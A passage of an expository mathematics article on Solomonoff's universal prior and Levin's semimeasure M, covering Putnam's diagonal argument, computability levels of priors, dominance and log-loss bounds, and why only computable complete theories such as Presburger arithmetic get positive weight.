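# Which theories a computable universal prior can give positive probability

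## Theories as bit sequences, and priors over them

A universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s, giving positive probability to every sequence that a program can print. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a general method of prediction. One starts with such a prior, observes the first bits of a sequence, and takes the conditional probability of the next bit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits the rigorous form of the idea to Leonid Levin's work of 1970 and 1971.

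A mathematical theory can also be written as a bit sequence. Once the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, a complete theory of arithmetic becomes an infinite sequence with a 1 for each sentence it accepts and a 0 for each sentence it rejects. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, implies that no program can print such a sequence if the theory is consistent. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a prior built from programs also gives zero probability to complete, consistent theories of arithmetic. This does not follow from Gödel's theorem alone, because a program that tosses coins can produce sequences that no program can produce without them.

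### Arithmetic as a sequence of bits

The language of arithmetic has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order, plus variables and the usual logical symbols. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, such as "every number is even or odd". The formula "$x$ is even" is not a sentence, because its truth depends on $x$. If we list all sentences by length, and alphabetically within each length, each sentence's position in the list is its Gödel number. Other numberings work equally well if a program can translate between sentences and numbers.

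Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms in this language. Its basic axioms describe how the operations work: $m+1$ is never 0, different numbers have different successors, $m+(n+1)=(m+n)+1$, $m\times(n+1)=(m\times n)+m$, and so on. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (Patey, 2016) lists them in full. PA also includes induction for every formula $\varphi$ of the language: if $\varphi(0)$ holds, and $\varphi(n+1)$ holds whenever $\varphi(n)$ does, then $\varphi$ holds of every number.

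A theory is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction, and complete if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation. A completion of PA is a consistent, complete theory that contains PA. Everything below assumes that PA is consistent, a question that Levin sets aside in *Forbidden Information*.

David Hilbert asked whether PA has a completion, and Levin observes that the literal answer is an easy yes. We can build one by going through the sentences in order, accepting each one that is consistent with PA and all earlier decisions, and rejecting the others. The procedure can always continue, because for any sentence $s$, adding $s$ or adding its negation keeps a consistent theory consistent in at least one of the two cases. But no program can carry it out, because accepting $s$ requires knowing that no proof of a contradiction will turn up, however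 long the search.

The completions of PA are the infinite paths through a tree of finite bit strings. Soare (2016), in *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes*, reads each string as the conjunction of the sentences marked 1 and the negations of the sentences marked 0. A string drops out of the tree when a systematic search finds a proof that its conjunction contradicts PA. Suppose that sentence 0 is "$0=1$", sentence 1 is "$0=0$", and sentence 2 is one that PA neither proves nor refutes. Then every string that begins with 1 or with 00 eventually drops out, while 010 and 011 both stay. An infinite sequence is a completion exactly when all its prefixes stay in the tree. The completions therefore form a Π⁰₁ class, or effectively closed set, which is a set of sequences for which a program can eventually recognise every non-member from some finite prefix.

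The theorem that gives the subject its difficulty is the following.

**Gödel–Rosser theorem.** If a program can list the axioms of a consistent extension of PA, the extension is incomplete.

It follows that no program outputs a completion. If one did, the sentences it marked 1 would form a computable list of axioms for a consistent extension of PA that decides every sentence. No program can list the axioms of a completion either, because another program could then compute the bits from that list. For each sentence $s$, it would search for a proof of $s$ and a proof of its negation in parallel, and one search would succeed because the theory is complete.

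According to *Extensional Independence* (2025), Gödel's argument needs the extension to be Σ₁-sound, which means in effect that whenever it proves that a program halts, the program does halt. Many completions fail this condition. For example, PA cannot refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent", so some completions contain it, even though PA does not prove a contradiction. Rosser replaced Gödel's sentence with one that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, its negation has a shorter one", and his argument needs only consistency. The theorem therefore covers false completions as well as the true one.

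PA has very many consistent completions that are false. Soare notes that a program can compute a sentence that a theory leaves open from a description of the theory, when the theory is PA together with any finite set of consistent decisions. The tree of completions therefore branches again below every surviving string, which gives it uncountably many paths. One of them is true arithmetic, the set of all sentences true of the ordinary whole numbers. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves "some number has property $A$" while refuting $A$ for each particular number. This is a stronger condition than consistency, and Levin remarks that true arithmetic is the only completion that meets it. For the question about priors, any consistent completion will do.

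### The universal partial predicate

Sentences and proofs are awkward objects to combine with probability. Levin locates the mathematical essence of Gödel's result in a simpler fact about programs with 0/1 outputs. Let $\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ be a computable list of all such programs, including those that run for ever on some inputs. Code pairs of numbers as single numbers, and define

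$$u(\langle e,x\rangle)=\varphi_e(x).$$

This $u$ is the universal partial predicate. It imitates every program on the list, and it has no value where the imitated program never halts. A total extension of $u$ is an infinite bit sequence that agrees with $u$ wherever $u$ has a value and fills the gaps in any way at all. No total extension is computable:

1. Suppose that a program computes a total extension $g$, and let $d(x)=1-g(\langle x,x\rangle)$.
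2. Then $d$ is a program with 0/1 outputs that always halts, so $d=\varphi_e$ for some $e$.
3. Hence $d(e)=\varphi_e(e)=u(\langle e,e\rangle)=g(\langle e,e\rangle)=1-d(e)$, which is impossible.

The same argument explains why the list has to include programs that sometimes fail to halt. If a program could list exactly the programs that always halt, $u$ would have no gaps, so $g$ could be $u$ itself, and $d$ would be missing from a list that should contain it. Sterkenburg starts from this fact to explain why Solomonoff's prior needs hypotheses that may break off.

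Extending $u$ and completing PA are interchangeable tasks, and Soare proves a general theorem that includes both directions.

Suppose first that $T$ is a completion of PA. PA can verify the result of any finite computation, so for each $n$ there is a sentence $s_n$, meaning "$u(n)=1$", that PA proves if $u(n)=1$ and refutes if $u(n)=0$. Let $g(n)$ be 1 if $T$ contains $s_n$ and 0 otherwise. If $u(n)$ is defined, $T$ contains whichever of $s_n$ and its negation PA proves, so $g(n)=u(n)$. If $u(n)$ is undefined, $T$ still contains $s_n$ or its negation because $T$ is complete, and either is acceptable.

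Conversely, suppose we have a total extension $g$ of $u$. We decide the sentences one at a time. At each step we have a finite set $F$ of earlier decisions, consistent with PA, and a new sentence $s$. A program searches in parallel for a contradiction from PA, $F$ and $s$, and for one from PA, $F$ and the negation of $s$. It outputs 0 if it finds the contradiction with $s$ first, and 1 if it finds the contradiction with the negation first. This program is on the list, so $g$ contains an answer for the pair $(F,s)$. We accept $s$ if the answer is 1 and its negation if the answer is 0. If only one choice is consistent, the search halts and $g$ must contain the correct answer. If both are consistent, the search never halts and $u$ is undefined there, so either answer is safe. The decisions therefore stay consistent at every step, and together they form a completion of PA.

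Each translation is a single program that works for all inputs of its kind, and Bienvenu and Porter (2014) rely on this uniformity in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*. If a coin-tossing program printed a total extension of $u$ with probability $p$, running its output through the translation would give a completion of PA with probability at least $p$. The same holds in the other direction, so a theorem about the probability of extending $u$ is also a theorem about the probability of completing PA.

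### Probability that leaks away

A probability measure on infinite bit sequences is fixed by the probability $\mu(x)$ that it gives to each finite string $x$ as an opening segment. The empty string has probability 1, and

$$\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x),$$

since after $x$ the next bit must be 0 or 1. The uniform measure, for example, gives every string of length $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$.

Programs do not always fit this rule, because a program may print $x$ and then run on for ever without printing another bit. A semimeasure makes room for this by weakening the equation to

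$$P(x0)+P(x1)\le P(x).$$

Here is a small case. Before each bit a program tosses two coins. If the first shows heads, it prints 0. If the coins show tails and then heads, it prints 1 and from then on nothing but 0s, with no more tossing. If both show tails, it enters an endless loop and prints nothing further. The opening of the tree looks like this:

```
(empty)   1
├─ 0      1/2
│  ├─ 00     1/4
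│  ├─ 01     1/8
│  └─ lost   1/8
├─ 1      1/4
│  ├─ 10     1/4
│  ├─ 11     0
│  └─ lost   0
└─ lost   1/4
```

Strings of length $n$ have total probability $1/2+1/2^{n+1}$, which is 3/4 for length 1 and 5/8 for length 2. Bienvenu and Porter compare a semimeasure to a flow that enters the tree at the root and drains away at some of the nodes. In this tree, half of the flow eventually drains away, and the other half is the probability that the program prints an infinite sequence.

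$P$ can have three levels of computability, from strongest to weakest, depending on how well a program can approximate its values. It is computable if some program takes a string $x$ and a margin of error and returns a fraction within that margin of $P(x)$. It is lower semicomputable if some program takes $x$ and produces estimates that never decrease and converge to $P(x)$, though there may be no way to tell how close a given estimate is. It is limit-computable if some program produces estimates that converge to $P(x)$, even if they rise and fall along the way.

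The halting problem, deciding which programs eventually stop, shows that the levels differ. Let $h(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ halts and 0 if it runs for ever. The function $h$ is lower semicomputable, because an estimate can start at 0 and rise to 1 if $p$ halts. It is not computable, because approximating it to within 1/4 would solve the halting problem. The function $1-h$ is limit-computable, because an estimate can start at 1 and drop to 0 if $p$ halts. It is not lower semicomputable, because a positive estimate that could never decrease would prove that $p$ runs for ever.

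Something is limit-computable exactly when a program can compute it with an oracle for the halting problem, a black box that answers whether any given program halts. Patey gives this equivalence for sets of numbers as Shoenfield's limit lemma. In one direction, one can use the oracle to check whether a changing 0/1 guess will ever change again, since a program that searches for the next change either halts or does not. In the other direction, one can run the oracle program without the oracle by using provisional answers to its queries. The computation makes only finitely many queries, so the provisional answers eventually settle, and so does the output.

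The lower semicomputable semimeasures, which form the middle level, are exactly the output probabilities of programs with access to coin tosses. This is a theorem of Levin and Alexander Zvonkin that Bienvenu and Porter use throughout. Such output probabilities are lower semicomputable because we can simulate the program on more and more sequences of tosses, for longer and longer. The total probability of the sequences found to print $x$ then approaches the program's probability of printing $x$ from below. The computable measures correspond to the coin-tossing programs that keep printing for ever with probability 1.

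At the weakest level, where the prior need only be limit-computable, it can give positive probability to a completion of PA. The halting oracle can decide whether the search for a contradiction ever ends, so it can carry out the accept-if-consistent procedure used to answer Hilbert, and the result is a limit-computable completion. A limit-computable measure could put all of its probability on that completion. *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010) gives the general result, Georg Kreisel's theorem that every nonempty effectively closed set has a member the halting oracle can compute. The question is harder when the prior has to come from programs without an oracle.

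### Weight

Comparing priors needs one more notion. $P$ dominates $Q$ if there is a constant $c>0$ with

$$P(x)\ge c\,Q(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

Mixtures are the standard source of examples of dominance. If $P$ is a weighted sum of $Q_0,Q_1,Q_2,\dots$ with positive weights $w_i$, then $P(x)\ge w_i Q_i(x)$ for each $i$, so $P$ dominates every $Q_i$. The universal semimeasure $M$, Levin's form of Solomonoff's prior, is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others.

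Let $X_n$ be the first $n$ bits of a single infinite sequence $X$. The weight of $X$ under $P$ is the limit of $P(X_n)$ as $n$ grows, which exists because $P(X_n)$ never increases. In the coin-tossing example, the sequence 1000… has weight 1/4. The sequence 0000… has weight zero, even though its prefix of length $n$ has positive probability $2^{-n}$.

For a closed set $C$ of sequences, let $C_n$ be the set of length-$n$ prefixes of its members. The weight of $C$ is

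$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sum_{x\in C_n}P(x).$$

When $P$ comes from a coin-tossing program, this is the probability that the program prints some member of $C$ in full. The formula requires $C$ to be closed. For example, if $C$ is the set of sequences that contain at least one 1, and the program prints only 0s, then the sums stay at 1 because every string is a prefix of some member, but the program never prints a member. This can't happen with a closed set, which contains every sequence whose prefixes are all prefixes of members. The completions of PA form a closed set because they are the infinite paths through the tree.

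If $P$ dominates $Q$ with constant $c$, the weight of any closed set under $P$ is at least $c$ times its weight under $Q$. Since $M$ dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, a closed set with weight zero under $M$ has weight zero under all of them, and no coin-tossing program prints a member of the set with positive probability.

None of this shows up in a finite prefix. $M$ dominates the uniform measure, so there is a constant $c>0$ with $M(x)\ge c\,2^{-n}$ for every string $x$ of length $n$. The first million verdicts of true arithmetic therefore have positive probability, like any other million bits, since a program can contain them. For every $n$, the length-$n$ prefixes of completions have positive total probability under $M$, and the question is whether this total stays above some fixed positive number or shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

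A set can also have positive weight when none of its members does. Under the uniform measure, each sequence has weight zero, but all of them together have weight 1. Levin describes an artificial theory $R$ whose completions form such a set. Like PA, $R$ has no completion whose axioms a program can list. Yet a program can list pairs of axioms such that a random choice of one axiom from each pair completes $R$ consistently with probability 99 per cent. Gödel's theorem excludes computable completions only individually, so it does not distinguish PA from $R$.

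## 1963–1970: Putnam's diagonal argument and the universal semimeasure

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula that would fix how strongly any body of evidence confirms any prediction. The proof applies to every computable prior, but not to Solomonoff's, which is not computable. Levin's version of 1970–71, the semimeasure $M$, is lower semicomputable rather than computable.

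### Two demands that conflict

A predictor is a rule that takes the bits observed so far and returns a probability for each value of the next bit. A measure $P$ gives a predictor by division, since after the string $x$ the bit $b$ has probability

$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives back $P$ of the string, so predictors and measures carry the same information as long as $P$ is never zero. A predictor learns a sequence if the probability it gives to the correct next bit tends to 1.

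In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg reduces Putnam's case to two demands on an inductive method. The method should learn every computable sequence, because Putnam thought that working scientists would eventually detect any computable pattern, and a formal reconstruction of what they do should too. The method should also be computable, since otherwise it is not an explicit method.

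No predictor meets both. Suppose that $p$ is computable, and build a sequence $z$ one bit at a time:

$$z_{n+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p(1\mid z_1\dots z_n)>\tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$z$ is computable because a program can generate it by running $p$ at each step. But $p$ gives every bit of $z$ a probability of at most one half, so $p$ never learns $z$.

This argument has a small gap if the program for $p$ returns approximations instead of exact fractions, because no approximation can settle the comparison when the true value is exactly one half. We can instead take an estimate accurate to within 1/10 and compare that with one half. The chosen bit then has probability at most 3/5, which is also enough for the argument.

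Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to which the construction applies. After $n$ bits of which $k$ were 1s, the rule gives probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next bit is 1. At the start this is 1/2, so $z$ begins with 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so the next bit is 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the next bit is 1, and so on. The resulting sequence, 101010…, defeats the rule, which gives its successive bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, never more than 1/2. A predictor that learns the alternation would do better on this sequence, but the construction would give a different sequence that defeats it.

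Every computable measure $P$ gives probability zero to some computable sequence $z$, because $z$ can be chosen so that $P(z_1\dots z_n)$ is at most $(3/5)^n$ for every $n$. The measure that puts all its probability on $z$ is also computable, and $P$ does not dominate it. So no computable measure dominates all the others.

Carnap replied that his published systems did not assume that observations are ordered, and that he would in any case only want to extrapolate laws of finite span, in which each bit depends on a fixed number of bits just before it. Putnam's own example was a sequence with a certain colour at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam thought that existing methods could establish it. Carnap's restriction removes the conflict, because a program can list all the deterministic laws of finite span, and a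 weighted average over the list is a computable predictor that learns every one of them. Laplace's rule still fails under this restriction, because it cannot learn 101010…, in which each bit depends only on the one before.

Putnam blamed Carnap's approach rather than the two demands, because he believed that another method met both. This method takes hypotheses in the order people propose them and always predicts with the first one that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the correct hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this method is no better off than a prior once we specify where the hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, the whole method is computable. The sequence that always does the opposite of what the method predicts is then also computable, and the method never finds its pattern.

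### Listing programs that may break off

The obvious way to learn every computable sequence is to average over all computable measures. Each one has a program, so there are only countably many, and we can number them $P_0,P_1,P_2,\dots$ and form

$$\sum_{i}2^{-(i+1)}P_i(x).$$

This sum dominates every $P_i$. According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff's 1964 paper includes this average among several proposals and notes that it is not computable.

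Putnam's argument implies that no program can list the computable measures. If one could, we could compute the sum to any accuracy by adding up enough terms, because the terms from $k$ onwards contribute at most $2^{-k}$ in total. The sum would then be a computable measure that dominates all computable measures, which his argument rules out.

The universal partial predicate $u$ avoids the same obstacle by imitating programs that sometimes run forever as well as those that always halt. For priors, we similarly list all coin-tossing programs, including those that may stop printing after finitely many bits. We don't have to check a program before listing it, because the output probabilities $Q_e$ of program number $e$ always form a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

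Levin and Zvonkin proved that the list includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Levin's dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971), shows how to build a program for any such semimeasure $P$. The infinite run of tosses gives the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. For each string $x$, we reserve a region of that interval and enlarge it whenever the estimate of $P(x)$ rises, so that its length approaches $P(x)$. The regions for $x0$ and $x1$ must lie inside the region for $x$ without overlapping. If the estimate for $x$ lags behind, we delay enlarging the other two until it catches up. There is always enough room in the end because $P(x0)+P(x1)\le P(x)$. The program reads tosses and prints $x$ as soon as the digits so far place the point inside the region for $x$, which happens with probability $P(x)$.

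### Two constructions of M

Choose positive computable weights $w_0,w_1,w_2,\dots$ with total 1, for example $w_e=2^{-(e+1)}$, and let

$$M(x)=\sum_{e}w_e\,Q_e(x).$$

$M$ is a semimeasure because the inequality $Q_e(x0)+Q_e(x1)\le Q_e(x)$ holds for each term and therefore for the sum. It is lower semicomputable because at stage $t$ we can add up the current estimates for the first $t$ programs, and this total never decreases as $t$ grows. It dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure because $M(x)\ge w_eQ_e(x)$ for each $e$. $M$ therefore belongs to the class it dominates, and some program on the list has the output probabilities $M$.

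That program tosses a coin until the first head and counts the number $e$ of tails before it. It then runs program $e$ on fresh tosses. The chance of choosing program $e$ is $2^{-(e+1)}$, so the probability that the output begins with $x$ is the sum above. This is the universal machine fed with coin flips, and it gives the same $M$ as the weighted sum.

Naming programs by counting tails gives program 1,000 a weight of only $2^{-1001}$, because its code is 1,001 tosses long. Levin's code doubles each binary digit of the program's number, then adds 01 so that the machine can detect the end. Number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 11001101. A number with $k$ binary digits takes $2k+2$ tosses, so the weight of program $e$ shrinks only about as fast as $1/e^2$. In general, a program with a code of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$.

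Different codes and numberings of programs lead to different versions of $M$. Each version dominates the others, so they all give positive weight to the same theories. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proves that we can also replace the fair coin with any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability, such as a biased coin. Running all suitable universal machines on that source produces the same family of priors as running them on the fair coin.

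Applying Putnam's construction to $M$ itself gives a sequence $z$ with $M(z_1\dots z_n)\le 2^{-n}$ for every $n$, so $z$ has weight zero. If $M$ were computable, $z$ would be computable too, and a program that prints $z$ would be on the list with some weight $w>0$. Then $M(z_1\dots z_n)$ would be at least $w$ for every $n$, which contradicts the bound of $2^{-n}$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this contradiction to show that $M$ is not computable. A program needs a halting oracle to compute $z$.

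The leak of probability in $M$ is also unavoidable. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that a lower semicomputable measure is always computable. The probabilities of the strings of length $n$ add up to 1, so

$$P(x)=1-\sum_{y\ne x,\ |y|=n}P(y),$$

and rising estimates for all the other strings give falling estimates for $x$. When the rising and falling estimates for $x$ are close enough, we know $P(x)$ to the accuracy we wanted. If $M$ did not leak, it would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply to it. Levin remarks that no measure is universal among the computable ones, and gives this as one of his reasons for introducing semicomputable measures.

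### How much M loses to any other predictor

Dominance has a direct meaning for prediction. If a predictor gives probability $q$ to the bit that occurs, its log loss for that step is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The loss is 0 when $q=1$, 1 bit when $q=1/2$, and 3 bits when $q=1/8$. For a predictor that comes from $P$, the losses along a string $x$ add up to $-\log_2 P(x)$, because the probabilities multiply to $P(x)$.

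Take any predictor on the list, with output probabilities $Q$ and weight $w$. From $M(x)\ge wQ(x)$ it follows that

$$-\log_2M(x)\ \le\ -\log_2Q(x)+\log_2\frac1w.$$

So the total loss of $M$ exceeds the other predictor's by at most $-\log_2w$. The bound holds for every string, with no assumption about where the bits come from. Sterkenburg calls the difference between the two losses regret, a standard term in the theory of prediction with expert advice.

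Suppose the other predictor has a code of 1,000 bits, so that $w=2^{-1000}$ and the regret is at most 1,000 bits. Suppose also that it always gives 1 a probability of 70 per cent, and that 700,000 of the first million bits are 1s. Its loss is then about 881,300 bits, and $M$'s loss is at most 1,000 bits more, or a thousandth of a bit per prediction. The 1,000-bit bound doesn't grow with the number of predictions, so after a billion bits the excess is at most a millionth of a bit per prediction.

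Suppose the 1,000 bits encode a program that prints one sequence, and we observe that sequence. The program's loss is zero, so the total loss of $M$ over the whole infinite sequence is at most 1,000 bits. Every time $M$ gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this happens at most 1,000 times. When the probability is below 90 per cent, $M$ loses at least 0.152 bits, so that happens fewer than 6,600 times. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 1, so $M$ learns the sequence. But the bound does not restrict when the failures occur. If the program stores 1,000 arbitrary bits and then prints 0s, there may be nothing to learn until the stored bits run out.

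Solomonoff published the corresponding theorem for random bits in 1978. If a computable measure $\mu$ with weight $w$ generates the bits, the squared differences between the probabilities that $M$ and $\mu$ give to the next bit have an expected sum over all time of at most $\tfrac12\ln(1/w)$, which is about 347 for a code of 1,000 bits. Hutter uses such bounds to prove that the predictions of $M$ converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1.

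A bound on loss does not guarantee that two predictors will agree on every sequence. Hutter gives an example with two equally weighted hypotheses, one saying that each bit is 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. On 010101…, both hypotheses fit equally well after every even number of bits. Their average gives the successive correct bits probabilities 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 3/8 and so on. Its predictions never converge to those of either hypothesis, although its total loss equals theirs after each pair of bits.

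The total loss of $M$ on the first $n$ bits of a sequence $X$ is $-\log_2M(X_n)$, so the loss stays bounded as $n$ grows exactly when $X$ has positive weight under $M$. A completion of PA therefore has positive weight exactly when $M$ can predict, with finite total loss, whether each successive sentence belongs to it.

### Which classes contain a universal member

A weighted sum of semimeasures stays at their level of computability for some classes but not for others. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, worked this out for seven classes of measures and semimeasures by determining, for each pair, whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other. Four basic results decide all 49 cases, and the 2005 paper gives the proofs. For a class compared with itself, the answers are as follows.

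| Class | Member that dominates the whole class |
|---|---|
| Computable measures | None |
| Computable semimeasures | None |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | $M$ |
| Limit-computable measures | None |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | None |

Lower semicomputable measures have no row of their own because they are the same as the computable measures.

Putnam's construction proves the first two rows. If a computable semimeasure $P$ gives some string probability zero, it fails to dominate the uniform measure, and we are done. Otherwise, we repeatedly extend the current string by the bit with the lower estimated probability under $P$. With accurate enough estimates, each step multiplies the string's probability under $P$ by at most 3/5, so the resulting computable sequence has weight zero under $P$.

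The same construction with a halting oracle proves the last two. If $P$ is limit-computable, a program with the oracle can compute $P$'s values to any accuracy, so it can build the sequence $z$ that $P$ predicts badly. Anything computable with the halting oracle is limit-computable, so the measure that puts all its probability on $z$ belongs to the class, and $P$ does not dominate it.

This argument fails for $M$. To choose the less probable of two extensions, we need to compare $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$, but we can only estimate these values from below, and the smaller estimate may later overtake the larger. We can make the comparison with a halting oracle, but the resulting sequence is not computable. The measure concentrated on it is therefore not lower semicomputable, so $M$ need not dominate it.

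A limit-computable measure can nevertheless dominate everything that $M$ dominates. Solomonoff obtained one by sharing out the lost probability at each step:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xb)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

starting from $M_{\text{norm}}=1$ for the empty string. Dividing by $M(x0)+M(x1)$ instead of the larger $M(x)$ can only raise the values, so $M_{\text{norm}}(x)\ge M(x)$ for every $x$. The new function is a true measure, but its values are built from quotients, and a program can no longer approximate them from below.

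When we ask whether a closed set of theories can get positive weight, $M$ can stand in for every lower semicomputable prior, but no single limit-computable prior can stand in for all the others at its level. Of Hutter's seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that any limit-computable prior can dominate. Hutter also mentions a larger class that has a universal member, the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures, which Jürgen Schmidhuber found.

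### Predictions are harder to compute than probabilities

$M$ itself is lower semicomputable, but a predictor uses the quotient $M(xb)/M(x)$. As the estimates of the numerator and the denominator both rise, the quotient may go up or down. The quotient is limit-computable, because both estimates converge and $M(x)$ is never zero. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that it is not lower semicomputable. A later proof by Sterkenburg is shorter:

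1. Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions of $M$ from below. Whenever $M(1\mid x)$ is greater than one half, the program's estimates eventually pass one half, so we can recognise the fact after a finite wait.
2. $M$ learns the sequence 111…, since it is computable. There is therefore some number $t_0$ such that, after $t_0$ 1s, $M$ gives the next 1 a probability above one half. We search through all the candidates in parallel until we find such a $t_0$, and then write down $t_0$ 1s followed by a 0.
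3. What we have written, continued with 1s for ever, is again a computable sequence, so $M$ learns that too. We search for a $t_1$ such that $M$ gives the next 1 a probability above one half after $t_1$ further 1s, write down those 1s, and add another 0.
4. Repeating this without end gives a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which had a probability below one half when it came. $M$ loses more than 1 bit at each of them, so its total loss is infinite. But the total loss of $M$ on any computable sequence is finite, which is a contradiction.

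This construction is close to Putnam's own argument. His second demand was originally weaker than computability. He required only that, for any computable pattern, one can compute how many further confirming observations are enough to raise the probability of the next one above one half. Steps 2 and 3 use only this weaker demand.

The first proof, by Leike and Hutter, used a different weakness of $M$. An earlier theorem provides a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but the probability that $M$ gives to these repeated bits does not tend to 1. (The odd-numbered bits cannot be computable, or $M$ would learn the whole sequence.) Leike and Hutter define a semimeasure that uses $M$'s predictions for the odd-numbered bits and gives each repetition probability 1. If $M$'s predictions were lower semicomputable, this semimeasure would be too, so $M$ would dominate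 it. On this sequence, the ratio of $M$ to the new semimeasure is the product of the probabilities that $M$ gives to the repetitions. Dominance would keep this product above a positive constant, so its factors would have to tend to 1, which contradicts the earlier theorem.

Anyone predicting with $M$ therefore has to stop at some estimate without knowing how good it is, or even whether it is too high or too low. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that this predictor never learns. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this to argue against the defence that computable approximations of $M$ are good enough. Shane Legg bounded how complex a computable predictor must be to learn all sequences up to a given complexity. Philosophers still dispute whether $M$ counts as a universal method.

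Weights can be even harder to compute. Let $\overline M(x)$ be the probability that the universal machine prints an infinite sequence beginning with $x$, which is the weight under $M$ of the set of all infinite extensions of $x$. Runs that print $x$ but later stop printing don't count. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines $\overline M$ is not even limit-computable. They use a property that no limit-computable procedure can decide, such as "program $n$ halts on every input". With probability $2^{-(n+2)}$, their machine prints $n+1$ ones and a zero, then another zero each time it confirms that program $n$ halts on one more input. This output is infinite exactly when program $n$ halts on every input.

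The rest of the machine treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. So if $x$ is the string of $n+1$ 1s followed by a 0, and $x'$ is the same string with 0s and 1s exchanged, $\overline M(x)$ exceeds $\overline M(x')$ by $2^{-(n+2)}$ when program $n$ halts on every input, and equals it otherwise. No program can produce estimates that converge to these two weights, because we could eventually tell from them whether program $n$ halts on every input. So even with a halting oracle, we cannot in general calculate the weight of a set of sequences to a given accuracy. To show that a set of theories has weight zero, we need an argument about the set itself.

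## 1956–1972: Which complete theories get positive weight

The answer for a single theory follows from a theorem older than Solomonoff's prior. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), by De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, proved that if a machine that can toss coins prints one particular infinite sequence with positive probability, some ordinary program prints that sequence too. Gerald Sacks proved this independently, according to Bienvenu and Porter. The theorem applies to the universal machine, whose output probabilities are $M$, so $M$ can give a single infinite sequence positive probability only if some ordinary program prints it.

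**Theorem on single sequences.** A sequence has positive weight under $M$ exactly when it is computable.

Every computable sequence has positive weight by dominance. The other direction needs a search.

### Finding the one heavy extension

Suppose that $X$ has weight $L>0$ under $M$.

1. The values $M(X_n)$ fall towards $L$, so some prefix $X_k$ has $M(X_k)<1.5L$.
2. For any length $n$ above $k$, the extensions of $X_k$ of that length have total probability at most $M(X_k)$. Two of them cannot both exceed $0.75L$, since together they would exceed $1.5L$.
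3. The correct extension $X_n$ does exceed $0.75L$, because $M(X_n)$ never falls below $L$.
4. To compute $X_n$, a program therefore improves its lower estimates of $M$ for all the extensions of $X_k$ of length $n$, and stops when one estimate passes $0.75L$. That extension is $X_n$.

The program needs a threshold it can store, and $0.75L$ may not be a fraction. Any fraction between $0.75L$ and $L$ will do instead.

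Take $L=0.30$. The prefix must have probability below 0.45, so suppose it has 0.42. The threshold is 0.225. To find the next ten bits, the program compares 1,024 extensions whose probabilities total at most 0.42. The correct one has at least 0.30, which leaves at most 0.12 for the other 1,023 together. At some stage the program may have found 0.11 for a wrong extension and only 0.02 for the correct one. But only the correct extension can reach 0.225, and it eventually must, so the program waits until an extension reaches that threshold.

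The prefix is necessary because up to three sequences could have weight 0.30, and the threshold alone would not distinguish them. The proof shows that a suitable prefix and threshold exist but gives no method for finding them.

Levin derived the same theorem in his dissertation by comparing $M$ with the lengths of programs. The decision complexity of a finite string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that returns the correct bit for each position in $x$, regardless of what it does beyond the end of $x$. Levin proved that this length differs from $-\log_2M(x)$, the total log loss of $M$ on $x$, by at most about twice its own logarithm, plus a constant.

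If $X$ has positive weight, the loss on its prefixes stays bounded, and so does their decision complexity. Only finitely many programs are short enough to meet that bound, so one of them must be correct on infinitely many prefixes of $X$, and therefore on every bit. For a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the program is about 1,000 bits long, give or take 20 bits plus the constant.

### Decidable theories and completions of PA

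The consistent complete theories with positive weight under $M$ are the computable ones, which are exactly those for which a program can list axioms.

Presburger arithmetic is a theory of this kind. It describes the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication, and Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that it is complete and decidable. It can express, for example, that every number from 8 upwards is a sum of 3s and 5s:

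$$\forall x\ge 8\ \exists y\,\exists z\ \ x=y+y+y+z+z+z+z+z.$$

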